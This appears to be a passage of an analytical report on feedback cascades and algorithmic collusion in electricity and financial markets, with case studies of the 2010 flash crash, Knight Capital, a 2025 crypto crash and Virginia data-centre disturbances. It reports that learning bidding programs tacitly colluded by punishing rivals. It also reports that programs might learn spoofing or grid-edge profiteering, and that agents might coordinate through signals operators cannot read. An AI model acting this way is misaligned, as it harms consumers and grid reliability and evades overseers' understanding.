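The researchers ran 18 versions of this market, with and without line limits, at three levels of demand and with three sets of costs. Without line limits, prices were only modestly above the competitive level and followed no clear pattern. Prices were much higher with line limits, and rose further when demand was higher or the generators' costs were more alike.

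To find out whether collusion was responsible, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three versions with line limits in which bids had settled down and at least one generator could have gained by changing its bid. They applied three tests:

- **Punishment.** They forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit and watched whether the others lowered their bids for a while and then raised them again.
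- **Short sight.** They retrained the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits, expecting lower bids.
- **Best responses.** They let the generators take turns choosing the most profitable bid for the current round. Under collusion, the first to change should gain initially and end up worse off.

| Version | Punishment | Short sight | Best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
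| Low demand, large cost differences | All three rivals lowered their bids, then recovered | No consistent fall in bids, but punishment vanished | Early gains, then generally lower profits |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three rivals reacted strongly | No consistent fall in bids, but punishment vanished | Early gains, then lower profits for all |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear punishment | Bids close to before, still no punishment | No such pattern |

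The researchers concluded that the results of the two low-demand versions were consistent with tacit collusion. They attributed the high prices in the medium-demand version to the network, which made some generators hard to replace, as B was in the two-node example.

The short-sight test supports this conclusion less than the other two do. The researchers counted it as passed because punishment disappeared, even though bids did not fall as predicted. But a program with almost no record of past rounds has little ability to respond to a rival's change of bid, whatever its reason for responding before. The steady bids are more informative. Removing memory or foresight removed most of the extra profit in the market of Calvano and colleagues, which had no power lines, but not in the electricity market. This suggests that line limits were keeping prices well above what they would otherwise have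 been, even where the programs colluded.

Two of the three versions passed the test, but this is little evidence of how common collusion would be, because the researchers picked the most suspicious versions. Every version they tested had line limits, so the experiment can't show whether those limits encourage collusion or only raise prices. The programs also had some help during training, when the part of each program that estimates future profits could use joint market information that competing firms would not normally share.

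Learning also took a long time. With one auction every five minutes, 100,000 rounds would take nearly a year. The programs of Calvano and colleagues needed an average of 850,000 rounds at a typical setting, which would take about eight years. They began raising prices much earlier, however. Demand and costs stayed fixed throughout the electricity experiment, but a real market would change many times during such a long period. A firm could train its program in a simulator first, but the program would then have learned to respond to simulated rivals.

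Tacit collusion is an interaction effect, because it depends on how each program responds to the others, but it need not be a cascade. Prices can stay high and steady for years without one event setting off another. Programs can also drive up a price together without colluding. *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion* (2024), by staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the rules for Australia's main electricity market, describes a case from Amazon. One bookseller's program set its price at 1.27 times a competitor's, and the competitor's program set its price at 0.9983 times the bookseller's. Each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27%, and in 2011 a textbook reached $23 million. This was a cascade, although the paper lists it as algorithmic collusion. Neither program had learned anything, and neither seller could expect to sell a book at that price.

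### When customers respond to the last price

The booksellers' prices exploded because each response was larger than the change that caused it. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, found a similar condition for electricity customers who don't submit bids but pay the wholesale price as it changes every few minutes. In the simplest version of their model, the operator assumes customers will use as much in the next interval as in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of supplying that amount. Customers then adjust their use in response to the price, which makes the forecast wrong.

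If generators supply s more megawatts for each extra euro, and customers use d fewer, then

next deviation from normal demand = −(d / s) × present deviation

Let s be 20 and d be 16, so that the response ratio is 0.8. A burst of activity lifts demand 100 MW above normal. The operator expects the same again and raises the price by €5, so customers use 80 MW less than normal. The operator then expects low demand and sets the price €4 below normal, so customers use 64 MW more than normal. The swings keep shrinking, to about 11 MW after ten intervals. If d is 24 instead, the ratio is 1.2, and the same initial rise leads to swings of 120 MW, then 144 MW. They would pass 600 MW after ten intervals if customers had enough equipment to switch on and off. As in a fire sale, each step causes the next, but here each step also reverses the direction of the one before.

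Roozbehani and colleagues proved that prices settle if this ratio, measured in percentage changes, stays below 1 at every price. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of their examples, the ratio reaches 2 at very low prices, but prices still settle because the ratio is below 1 around the normal price.

A stable market can still be very volatile. If small random disturbances keep arriving, the upper limit on the fluctuations is proportional to 1 / (1 − θ), where θ is the largest value of the ratio. The average size of a cascade in a branching process has the same form. Raising θ from 0.8 to 0.95 makes the limit four times as high. In simulations of a day with five-minute prices, volatility increased as more of the demand responded to prices. In one market where nearly all demand responded, prices were 51 times as volatile as when demand ignored them. Forecasting from several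 past intervals instead of one helped little. Once θ was above 1.05, no such forecast tested could steady the market from every starting point.

A thermostat with a fixed rule can respond to prices, so this instability does not require AI. AI that manages heating, car charging and home batteries would matter mainly by making more demand respond to prices. The model leaves out limits on lines and generators, but its most questionable assumption is that the operator never learns how customers react. An operator who knew that a €5 increase would cut demand by 80 MW would not forecast demand 100 MW above normal for another interval.

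The result can be reconciled with advice from the AEMC's staff, who recommend more responsive demand as a protection against collusion because sellers gain less from a high price if customers can use less. The swings arise because customers respond after the operator has set the price. If customers submitted bids in advance, stating how much they would use at each price, the operator could account for their response when setting the price. Customers would then restrain the sellers without causing the swings.

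### Automated bidding in Australia

Australia's National Electricity Market holds an auction every five minutes and sets one price per region. Each generator or battery chooses ten price levels the day before, and can then rebid by moving capacity between them until just before the auction. According to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026), rebids increased from 5.4 million in 2020 to 73 million in 2025. Batteries accounted for 49 million of the 2025 total, up from 2.6 million. New participants explain only a small part of the growth, since the number of registered units rose from 295 to 420.

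Frequent rebidding makes sense for batteries. Energy sold now is not available later, so the lowest price worth accepting changes with the battery's remaining charge and with the forecast. A battery can also earn money by standing ready to correct the grid's frequency, and its software has to compare that income with what it could earn from selling energy. These frequency services accounted for 68 million of the year's 79 million bids.

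The effect of automated bidding on prices is harder to establish than its growth. Energy prices were lower in 2025 than in 2024 at all times of day, and frequency services cost less than in any year since 2016. The Australian Energy Regulator partly credits new batteries. But those batteries would have added supply however they bid, so the figures do not isolate the effect of automation.

Evidence of harm from automation is also thin. The regulator found no sustained market power across the market, although it could not fully explain some companies' bids by market conditions. In its clearest example, rebidding by coal plants between May and August 2024 drove up prices and led to a week of capped prices in New South Wales. In the same state in 2025, batteries whose owners also had other plants offered less cheap capacity when supply was tight than independent batteries did. This may be a use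 of market power, but it is not evidence of collusion, because high prices also benefit the owner's other plants, which would give a human trader the same incentive to offer less.

Collusion between automated bidders is still only suspected. The Australian Energy Regulator says one way it could happen is if competitors use the same outside AI system, which treats their combined capacity as a block. In the two-node example, a program that bid for both halves of B could set both bids at €80 without having to learn to punish undercutting.

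The AEMC's staff argue that the market is especially exposed to collusion by algorithm because one generator's electricity is the same as another's, demand hardly responds to price, and bidders compete every five minutes and know a lot about one another. The ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of the electricity in 2023. For evidence from a real market, the staff cite a study by Assad and others of German petrol stations, where margins rose by 9% on average after stations adopted pricing algorithms and by 29% where two stations shared a postcode area. That makes collusion by algorithm more plausible in general, but petrol stations have no transmission line limits or central auction.

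Declan Kelly makes the opposite case in RenewEconomy's *It’s been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms*. Kelly argues that bidding software lets small companies compete without a costly team of traders, which weakens the large companies that have long dominated the market. Kelly also doubts that batteries would learn to collude, because their owners set their own limits on the software and have different aims. Some batteries serve a larger company's portfolio, and others have long-term contracts. These differences probably do make collusion harder. Two of Kelly's other arguments are weaker. One is that a battery could profit by breaking away from the group, but so could the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, and the threat of punishment stopped them. The other is that software companies don't want to build programs that collude, but nobody designed the experimental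 programs to collude either.

How the software works also matters. Fluence, which sells a bidding system for batteries, told a consultation that the systems now in use differ fundamentally from the pricing algorithms in the AEMC's paper. Fluence has an interest in saying so, but software that only forecasts prices and plans the best use of a battery would not learn to punish rivals, whereas software that experiments with bids and learns from the results might. The number of rebids does not show which kind of software a bidder is using.

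A regulator would find it difficult to tell from bids alone whether AI bidders are colluding. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou could force a generator to change its bids and retrain the others without memory, which nobody can do in a live market. The AEMC's staff say that knowing what information an algorithm uses may not reveal whether it can collude, and that making firms reset and retrain their software would be impractical. For coal and gas plants, the Australian Energy Regulator looks for bids well above estimated fuel and running costs. But the main cost of selling from a battery is losing the chance to sell later, which depends on a forecast, so a high bid may be an attempt to raise the price or a sensible decision to wait.

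### A scenario for the smart grid

Darius and colleagues go much further than this record in their smart-grid scenario. They assume that AI agents will run household devices, trade on behalf of groups of homes and help operators control the network. They describe several ways such a system could fail, some better supported by evidence than others.

One risk is herding, in which a favourable forecast leads some trading programs to buy electricity, others buy because the price is rising, and news of the rise attracts more buyers until the price crashes. Darius and colleagues cite a study of herding in energy markets during oil-price swings and other crises, but it does not concern AI agents. Australian batteries seem to trade against price trends, because they earn money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive. The Australian Energy Regulator finds that they appear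 to be reducing both negative and very high prices. Herding is more plausible in contracts for future electricity, which traders can hold and resell.

The scenario also includes tacit collusion through a shared software supplier. The experiments support the general mechanism, and the Australian regulator takes the risk seriously but has not established a case.

In another part of the scenario, prices become chaotic when trend followers interact with traders who bet against trends and with programs that send misleading signals. This argument is based on an analogy with other complex systems. The lagged-price model is a better guide for now because it gives a condition that an operator could measure and shows that swings can grow without manipulation.

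Darius and colleagues worry most about agents that develop their own signals to coordinate the grid. Operators could not read these signals, so they might not notice a fault until it had spread. In one experiment they cite, agents learned when a message was worth sending. They sent up to 30 to 40% fewer messages and kept the voltage at least as steady as before. This is evidence that such coordination can work, but the danger remains a conjecture.

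A high price does not by itself cut off anyone's power, because the operator keeps dispatch within the limits of the lines. The AEMC's staff suggest a more direct link between bidding and blackouts: self-learning programs might learn to profit by pushing the power system to the edge of its safe operating range. The grid would then have less room to absorb a physical failure. Automated bidding is also most concentrated in frequency services, which help the grid absorb such failures. A faulty update to a widely used bidding program could therefore withdraw many batteries from those services at once.

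## Market crashes reconstructed from trading records

No one has yet documented a cascade among AI traders in a real market. The closest evidence comes from crashes in which older programs with fixed rules traded with one another and with people. Exchanges record every trade, so researchers can reconstruct some of these crashes second by second.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Its price follows the index, so a fund that owns many shares can sell E-minis as insurance. If shares fall, the fund gains on the futures. In May 2010 one contract represented about $50,000 of shares.

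The main official reconstruction is the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) wrote with staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of US share markets. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, quote its account at length. In New York time, the main events were:

| Time | Event |
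|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them while the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading in the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
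| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the fall, and most shares have recovered |

The first buyers of the company's contracts included ordinary investors, high-frequency traders and arbitrageurs. High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell many times a second, while arbitrageurs profit from price gaps between linked markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-mini futures that had become cheap and sold the matching shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades spread the fall in prices from futures to shares.

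High-frequency traders quickly resold the contracts they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 busiest high-frequency accounts did 29% of the day's trading but together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, roughly a twentieth of the company's order. Their reselling added to trading volume but did not move the contracts to buyers who wanted to keep them. Shortly before the pause, these accounts sold about 2,000 contracts they had built up earlier, and the price dropped further.

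The exchange's software started the pause automatically, as it does when waiting stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price reaches a certain level, would push the price beyond a set limit. For five seconds traders could enter and cancel orders but could not trade. The pause covered only the E-mini futures. In some individual shares, small investors' stop-loss orders kept arriving and met very few buyers, so those prices kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

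### A sale tied to trading volume

The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, measured in contracts, regardless of price or time. The rule used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. But volume also rises when traders resell contracts to one another, and the program's own sales gave them more to resell.

Suppose other investors trade B contracts a minute for reasons of their own, and each contract the program sells changes hands m more times before the minute ends. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, then

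next S = 0.09 × [B + (1 + m) × S]

The factor 0.09 × (1 + m), where m is the number of resales per contract, works like a propagation ratio. With B = 20,000 and no resales, the program's sales settle at about 2,000 contracts a minute. With five resales per contract, the factor is 0.54 and sales settle at about 3,900 a minute. With more than about ten resales, the factor exceeds 1 and sales grow every minute until the order is complete. These numbers are only an illustration, because worried investors were also trading more for their own reasons. A test on recorded data would not have shown this effect because the recorded volume is fixed.

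The rule alone can't explain the crash, because the program sold even faster during the recovery. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that regulators found one firm had sold but not bought between 2:32 and 2:51. If that firm was the fund company and completed its order in that time, it sold about 2,600 contracts a minute while the price was falling and about 7,300 a minute after the pause, while the price was rising. The price rose despite the faster selling because others had become more willing to buy.

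The square-root law leads to the same conclusion. The order was 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, so with a daily volatility of 2% it would normally move the price by about 0.2%. The Dow Jones, another index of large companies, was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest point that afternoon. Part of that fall came before 2:32, but the rest was still many times larger than the order would have caused with the usual supply of buyers.

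### The dispute over the cause

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, rejected the emphasis on one seller. In a reply that the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduces in part, the company pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. It called the orders legitimate hedging and argued that market sentiment had changed well before they arrived. Fortune (2016) reports that many others also criticised the staff's conclusion.

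CME's percentages are correct but use the wrong total, because much of the volume consisted of contracts that fast traders bought and soon resold, and prices respond mainly to net buying or selling. Kirilenko and colleagues separated out accounts whose holdings changed substantially over the day. During the fall, the sellers among them sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought, almost the same as the 35,000 or so that the program sold in those minutes. If everyone else had acted the same way without the program, buying and selling by these accounts would have been nearly equal. But other funds might have sold more if this one had not pushed the price down first.

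The account-level records also gave little support to the widespread suspicion that high-frequency traders switched to a more dangerous strategy in the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues compared how these traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second, on the three previous days and while the price was falling on 6 May, and found hardly any significant difference. The slower market makers did change their behaviour.

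Traders can add to a crash without changing their strategy. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders made about 34% of the sales that accepted a waiting bid. Their share rose to 55% for the last 100 contracts before the best bid disappeared and the price dropped a step, then fell to 15% at the new price. They sold quickly to the last bidders and then left most of the selling to others. The pattern on 6 May was similar. This behavior moves the price by a fraction of a cent on a typical share when new bids soon replace the old ones, but it speeds up the fall when new bids stop coming.

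Records of completed trades omit cancelled orders, so a firm that withdrew all its bids at 2:44 would appear only to trade less. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore could not observe the withdrawal of liquidity directly. They also did not treat their measurements as proof of cause, because prices and traders' holdings influence each other.

Another explanation is that arbitrage between markets stopped. An investor in the United States can trade the same share on many exchanges, and arbitrageurs keep its prices on them close together. Menkveld (2017) explains that they buy where a large seller is active and quickly resell elsewhere, which connects the seller to buyers in other markets. If they stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in that market. Under the square-root law, confining an order to a market with a tenth of the usual volume would make its price impact about three times as large.

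In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen compared prices across markets during the crash. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they found that prices of the same share diverged just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. They call their evidence suggestive. The timing supports them, but arbitrageurs may have left because they saw trouble coming, in which case the price gaps were an early symptom of the crash. Their account also complicates the staff's account. Arbitrage spread the fall to shares but also brought buyers to the futures, so cutting the link between the two markets would have protected shares at the expense of futures.

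Five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Sarao's program kept several very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so they almost never traded. The orders made it look as if many traders wanted to sell. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program ran for more than four hours on 6 May and changed its orders over 81,000 times. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all visible sell orders.

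Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book that day, but the crash might have happened without his orders. The program cancelled them at 2:40, about five minutes before the pause, so they were absent during the last part of the fall. Sarao used the same technique about 3,650 times over several years, according to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), and the market did not crash on the other days. The spoofing charge in that agreement concerns a day in March 2014, although the wider fraud to which he also pleaded guilty includes 6 May.

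These explanations are compatible, since a large sale, false sell orders and weakening links between markets could each have made the fall worse. Order records can show what Sarao displayed and cancelled, account records show who sold to whom, and price comparisons show when prices in different markets diverged. None of this evidence can show how far the price would have fallen if one factor had been absent, because only a simulation can rerun the market without it.

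### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Two years later, a faulty program caused a much cruder error at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's system divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before a new trading service opened on 1 August, a technician installed new software on seven of the system's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software used the same internal signal that had once switched this function on. The function had originally stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and never retested the function.

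When the market opened, Knight's eighth server, which lacked the new software and was running an old function, kept sending orders without stopping. The system turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 shares in about 45 minutes. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which made them run the old function too. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own, and lost more than $460 million.

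The effects reached other traders. In 37 of the shares, Knight accounted for over half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. But no general crash followed, even though Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, more than the $4.1 billion sale of 2010.

The SEC investigated Knight's missing controls but not why the damage stopped where it did. Judging by the SEC's figures, the damage may have stopped because Knight's purchases and sales nearly cancelled out. Knight bought 80 stocks and sold 74 others, for a net purchase of only $350 million. That would have had little effect on the market as a whole, and few other programs would have had a reason to sell everything. In 2010, by contrast, all the contracts were traded in one direction, in a single market that arbitrageurs linked to every large stock.

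Other traders also counteracted Knight's error. A mistaken order attracts trades in the opposite direction as long as other traders still have a view of what the share is worth, and whoever sold to Knight at too high a price gained. Knight's loss was therefore mostly a transfer to other traders, though some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have.

Only one firm, Knight, ran the faulty software, and it had enough capital to absorb most of the loss. Neither condition was guaranteed. Knight did fall short of the capital that regulators require, and a larger loss might have forced someone to sell its positions in a hurry. If ten brokers had used the same system from one supplier, the error would have hit a large part of the market at once.

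Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading. In October 2011 it ran a weekend exercise with artificial data, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks kept using that data to set real prices. The data caused harm only once a program used it to trade with others outside the bounded test environment. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that specific fault but never asked whether its systems could stop erroneous orders in general.

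### Forced sales in the crypto crash of October 2025

Unlike the previous two events, the crash in crypto-assets on 10 October 2025 depended mainly on borrowed money. One exchange publishes every forced sale, so researchers could study the feedback unusually closely.

Most trading in crypto-assets uses perpetual futures, contracts with no end date that let people trade with large amounts of borrowed money. In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025), a trader deposits $1,000 and takes a position worth $10,000, so a 10% fall would wipe out the deposit. To protect others from losses, the exchange automatically closes, or liquidates, the position after a 9% fall. It does this by selling, which may push the price down far enough to trigger the next trader's liquidation. This is the fire-sale mechanism with almost no delay, because the exchange sells without first asking the trader for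 more money.

If a $10,000 position is backed by a $1,000 deposit and the price falls 12% before the exchange can sell, the loss is $1,200, which is $200 more than the deposit covers. When such shortfalls exceed its insurance fund, the exchange uses automatic deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders who bet on a fall and uses part of their profits to cover the gap.

On 10 October, the US government unexpectedly announced high tariffs on Chinese imports. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) cites an estimate that exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counted about $2 billion of positions that the exchange Hyperliquid closed by automatic deleveraging that day, mostly in the five minutes from 21:16 UTC.

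Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used Hyperliquid's records to estimate the propagation ratio, which here means the dollars of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling causes. It is the product of how far a forced sale lowers the price and how much new forced selling a fall of that size causes.

| Universal time | Price fall per $10 million of forced sales | Forced sales per 1% price fall | Propagation ratio |
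|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 0.10% | $3 million | 0.03 |
| 10 October, 18:00 to 20:50 | 0.10% | $10 million | 0.10 |
| 20:50 to 21:20 | 0.03% | $59 million | 0.20 |
| 21:20 to 22:10 | 0.21% | $7 million | 0.14 |
| 22:10 to 24:00 | 2.4% | $0.1 million | 0.03 |

In the worst half hour, $10 million of forced sales lowered the price enough to cause about $2.4 million of further forced sales in total, so the cascade was far from sustaining itself. By these figures, forced sales in Hyperliquid's order book lowered the price by about 2% in a half hour when its falls totaled about 11%. The rest came from other sellers, including those on other exchanges. Most of the crash would then be a common shock, which the cascade made modestly worse.

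Hyperliquid's handling of liquidations helped keep the ratio low. In the worst minute, 21:19, it had to close $641 million of positions, but its backstop took over $576 million directly and only $64 million went through the order book. Sales outside the order book do not lower the displayed price, so they do not trigger further liquidations. Garcia Seuma predicts a higher ratio on exchanges without such a backstop, but nobody has yet tested this prediction.

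Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $52 million more profit from successful traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. Some of those traders may have held their positions as insurance for coins they owned. Once the exchange closed those positions, they had a reason to sell the coins, which would have spread the selling pressure to another market.

The low ratio warrants caution because it depends on how one measures price impact. The estimate for the worst half hour assumes that a forced sale moved the price only a third as much as on the previous day, yet the quoted cost of trading on Hyperliquid rose to between three and nine times its normal level during the crash. With the previous day's price impact, the ratio would be about 0.6, and with three times that impact, it would be well above 1. Large sales move prices less per dollar than small ones, which may explain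 part of the difference.

Garcia Seuma's second estimate does not rely on price impact. It compares forced sales of $644 million in the first half hour with a total of $733 million over almost 16 hours, which implies a ratio of 0.12. But it treats all forced sales in the first half hour as part of the original shock. An exchange can liquidate a position in seconds, so the estimate could leave out many rounds of a chain reaction within that half hour. A third estimate, based on the timing of forced sales, also fell during the crash, although Garcia Seuma notes that its absolute level is unreliable.

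The largest uncertainty is the effect of other exchanges. A forced sale on Hyperliquid lowers prices elsewhere, which forces sales there and lowers the price on Hyperliquid again. A ratio for one exchange leaves out this loop, as Garcia Seuma acknowledges. The ratio for the whole market could therefore be higher, but nobody has measured by how much. The Hyperliquid estimate may already include some of the effect, since sales were taking place on other exchanges at the same moments.

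The bitcoin price before this crash showed no reliable sign of a slow build-up that would have given traders time to react. Garcia Seuma's earlier study, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), looked for a known warning sign, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. The sign appeared in only 4 of 39 versions of the test on that price.

### What changes when traders can adapt

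As of 2026, no regulator, exchange or research group is known to have attributed a market crash to LLM agents. This is only weak evidence that agents have caused no trouble, because even the detailed records from 2010 identify accounts, not the kind of software behind them. An agent's part in a smaller disturbance could easily go unnoticed. But the three events above needed nothing more advanced than fixed rules and human decisions.

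Much of what these reconstructions show would apply to any trader, human or AI. A liquidation rule closes an AI agent's position at the same price as a person's, arbitrage spreads a fall in prices from one market to another no matter who started it, and a large sell order cannot be filled if there are no bids left. Investigators can therefore use past crashes to find where a market is fragile.

Past crashes are a much poorer guide to how AI agents would respond. High-frequency traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the three days before, so someone with those records could have predicted their reaction to falling prices quite well. The learning programs of Dou and colleagues were less stable, since a change in the amount of random trading could make them collude or compete. An agent that reasons about its situation might do better than a fixed rule. If told to sell 75,000 contracts,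 it could notice that buyers were disappearing and wait. It might equally decide to finish selling before everyone else, and thousands of agents running on the same model might make that decision at the same time.

Sarao could mislead trading programs only through the order book, but LLM agents can also receive false information through news, company reports and one another's messages. INSEAD Knowledge mentions a 2013 flash crash that followed a false report of explosions at the White House, sent from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, some models responded strongly to hostile commentary.

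Finding the cause afterwards would also be harder. Knight's error came from one server and one misplaced counter, and an engineer could have reproduced it. An LLM agent's order may depend on a news item, the exact wording of its instructions and a random choice among possible answers. The crime of spoofing requires an intent to cancel the orders, which prosecutors could show in Sarao's case. But a program that learns by trial and error that large cancelled orders are profitable may leave no evidence that anyone intended it. Account-level records would show what such an agent had traded, but to find out why, investigators would also need the text it had read, the model version and the rewards used in its training.

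## Grid disturbances reconstructed by investigators

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a 230-kilovolt power line failed in Ashburn, Virginia, in the middle of a large cluster of data centres. Protective equipment disconnected the line correctly, and no other line failed. Yet within two minutes, data centres that had been drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to their own backup power. This was nearly 4% of demand on the PJM grid, which covers much of the eastern United States. PJM calls it the largest such event in its history.

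Protective devices with fixed settings, ordinary software and human operators caused this disturbance and the others described here. As in the market crashes, no AI agents made decisions. The data centres may well have been running AI programs, but simple electrical controls disconnected them from the grid.

### Two waves of data centres

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion, the local power company. A wire had pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. The resulting short circuit lowered the voltage nearby until circuit breakers cut off the line, at most 50 milliseconds later. Breakers then reconnect a line automatically, because many short circuits, such as those from lightning, have ended by then. This one was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect the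 line lowered the voltage again.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Each end of the line reconnects in turn and disconnects again |
| 7:56:33 | Data centres drawing 2,970 MW leave the grid |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | The last attempt at each end fails |
| 7:57:40 | Data centres drawing another 1,099 MW leave |
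| 7:57:40 to 7:58:14 | Three capacitor banks, which raise voltage, disconnect |
| 7:59:05 and 7:59:55 | Two reactors, which lower voltage, connect |

The first wave was a common shock, because each data centre responded to the dips and not to the others disconnecting. PJM describes the second wave as a cascade. The first wave removed 2,970 MW of demand, which raised the voltage, and the high voltage made more data centres switch to backup power.

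The timing leaves some doubt about this. The second wave came ten seconds after the last failed attempt to reconnect the line, much as the first had come three seconds after an earlier attempt. Dominion's engineers concluded that data centres left the grid during the reconnection attempts. Some of the second group may therefore have responded to the last dips, in which case they would have left anyway. The data centres' own protection records could show whether this happened.

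If the first wave caused all of the second, each megawatt that disconnected caused another 0.37 MW to disconnect. This is an upper estimate of the propagation ratio, measured in megawatts rather than events. If the ratio had stayed constant, a third wave of about 400 MW would have followed, and the total would have approached 4,700 MW. Neither PJM nor Dominion reported a third wave.

The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, more than the reported total of about 3,800 MW. The reported total matches two measurements of overall demand, which fell by 3,779 MW across PJM (from 99,984 to 96,205 MW) and by 3,869 MW in Dominion's area. Both are net changes, so they would be smaller than the sum of the two waves if some customers reconnected or began using more power in the meantime. This could easily account for a gap of 200 to 300 MW.

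But it does not explain the times. PJM's demand reached its lowest point at 7:56:45, nearly a minute before the second wave in Dominion's timeline. By then it had fallen about 800 MW more than the first wave alone would explain. The clocks may have differed, or part of the second wave may have disconnected earlier than the timeline shows. If so, the attempts at 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 came too late to have caused that part, which would strengthen PJM's explanation. The total of 3,800 MW is therefore more certain than the division into two waves.

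### Why the Virginia disturbance died out

The sudden surplus of generation raised the frequency from about 60 to 60.092 cycles a second. The surplus spread from PJM's grid across the Eastern Interconnection, the much larger system it belongs to, whose generators all turn in step. PJM's exports to its neighbours rose by about 3,200 MW in half a minute. Operators then reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, less than the 30 the rules allow. Henry notes in *Large Load Risk* that recovery still took longer than usual because the change was so large.

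A cascade was more likely to spread through changes in voltage. In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, swings back and forth between equipment without doing any work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Power lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded but produce it when lightly loaded, which helps explain why the voltage rose when the data centres disconnected.

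In Virginia, high voltage also triggered responses that lowered it. Capacitor banks disconnected automatically, and operators took further action. Nearby generators absorbed more reactive power, up to 266 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) in Dominion's example. More data centres could probably still have disconnected, since the separate peak loads of the two main clusters add up to more than 6,400 MW. The customers that had disconnected returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

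### Three dips within a minute

A similar disturbance in Dominion's area on 10 July 2024 shows why so many data centres can disconnect at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces standards for the continent's main grids, reconstructs it in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A device that protects a line from lightning failed, and repeated attempts to reconnect the line caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42–66 milliseconds and lowered the local voltage to 25–40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid, all of it from data centres, and the power company's equipment disconnected none of it.

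In a short dip, a data centre's batteries take over and usually return the load to the grid soon afterwards. Some sites instead use diesel generators with flywheels, and staff typically have to switch the load back by hand. Many data centres also had a control that counts dips and moves the whole site to backup power, typically after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

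The other five dips came 0.5, 15.9, 21.3, 76.2 and 81.7 seconds after the first. A control that acted on the fourth dip within a minute would also have moved the site to backup, about five seconds later than it actually moved. A control that acted on the fifth would not have, because no 60-second period contained more than four dips. The power company could also have prevented the switch by waiting over a minute before its second round of attempts. If the later intervals had stayed the same, no minute would then have contained more than two dips.

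The counting control resembles an agent in Watts's threshold model, which acts after receiving enough signals. But the signals here came from the faulty line, not from other data centres, so the loss was a common shock. The voltage then rose to 7% above normal, and NERC describes no second wave. In 2026, the first wave also followed several dips within half a minute, which fits the same kind of control. PJM says only that the likely cause is how data centres respond to voltage changes.

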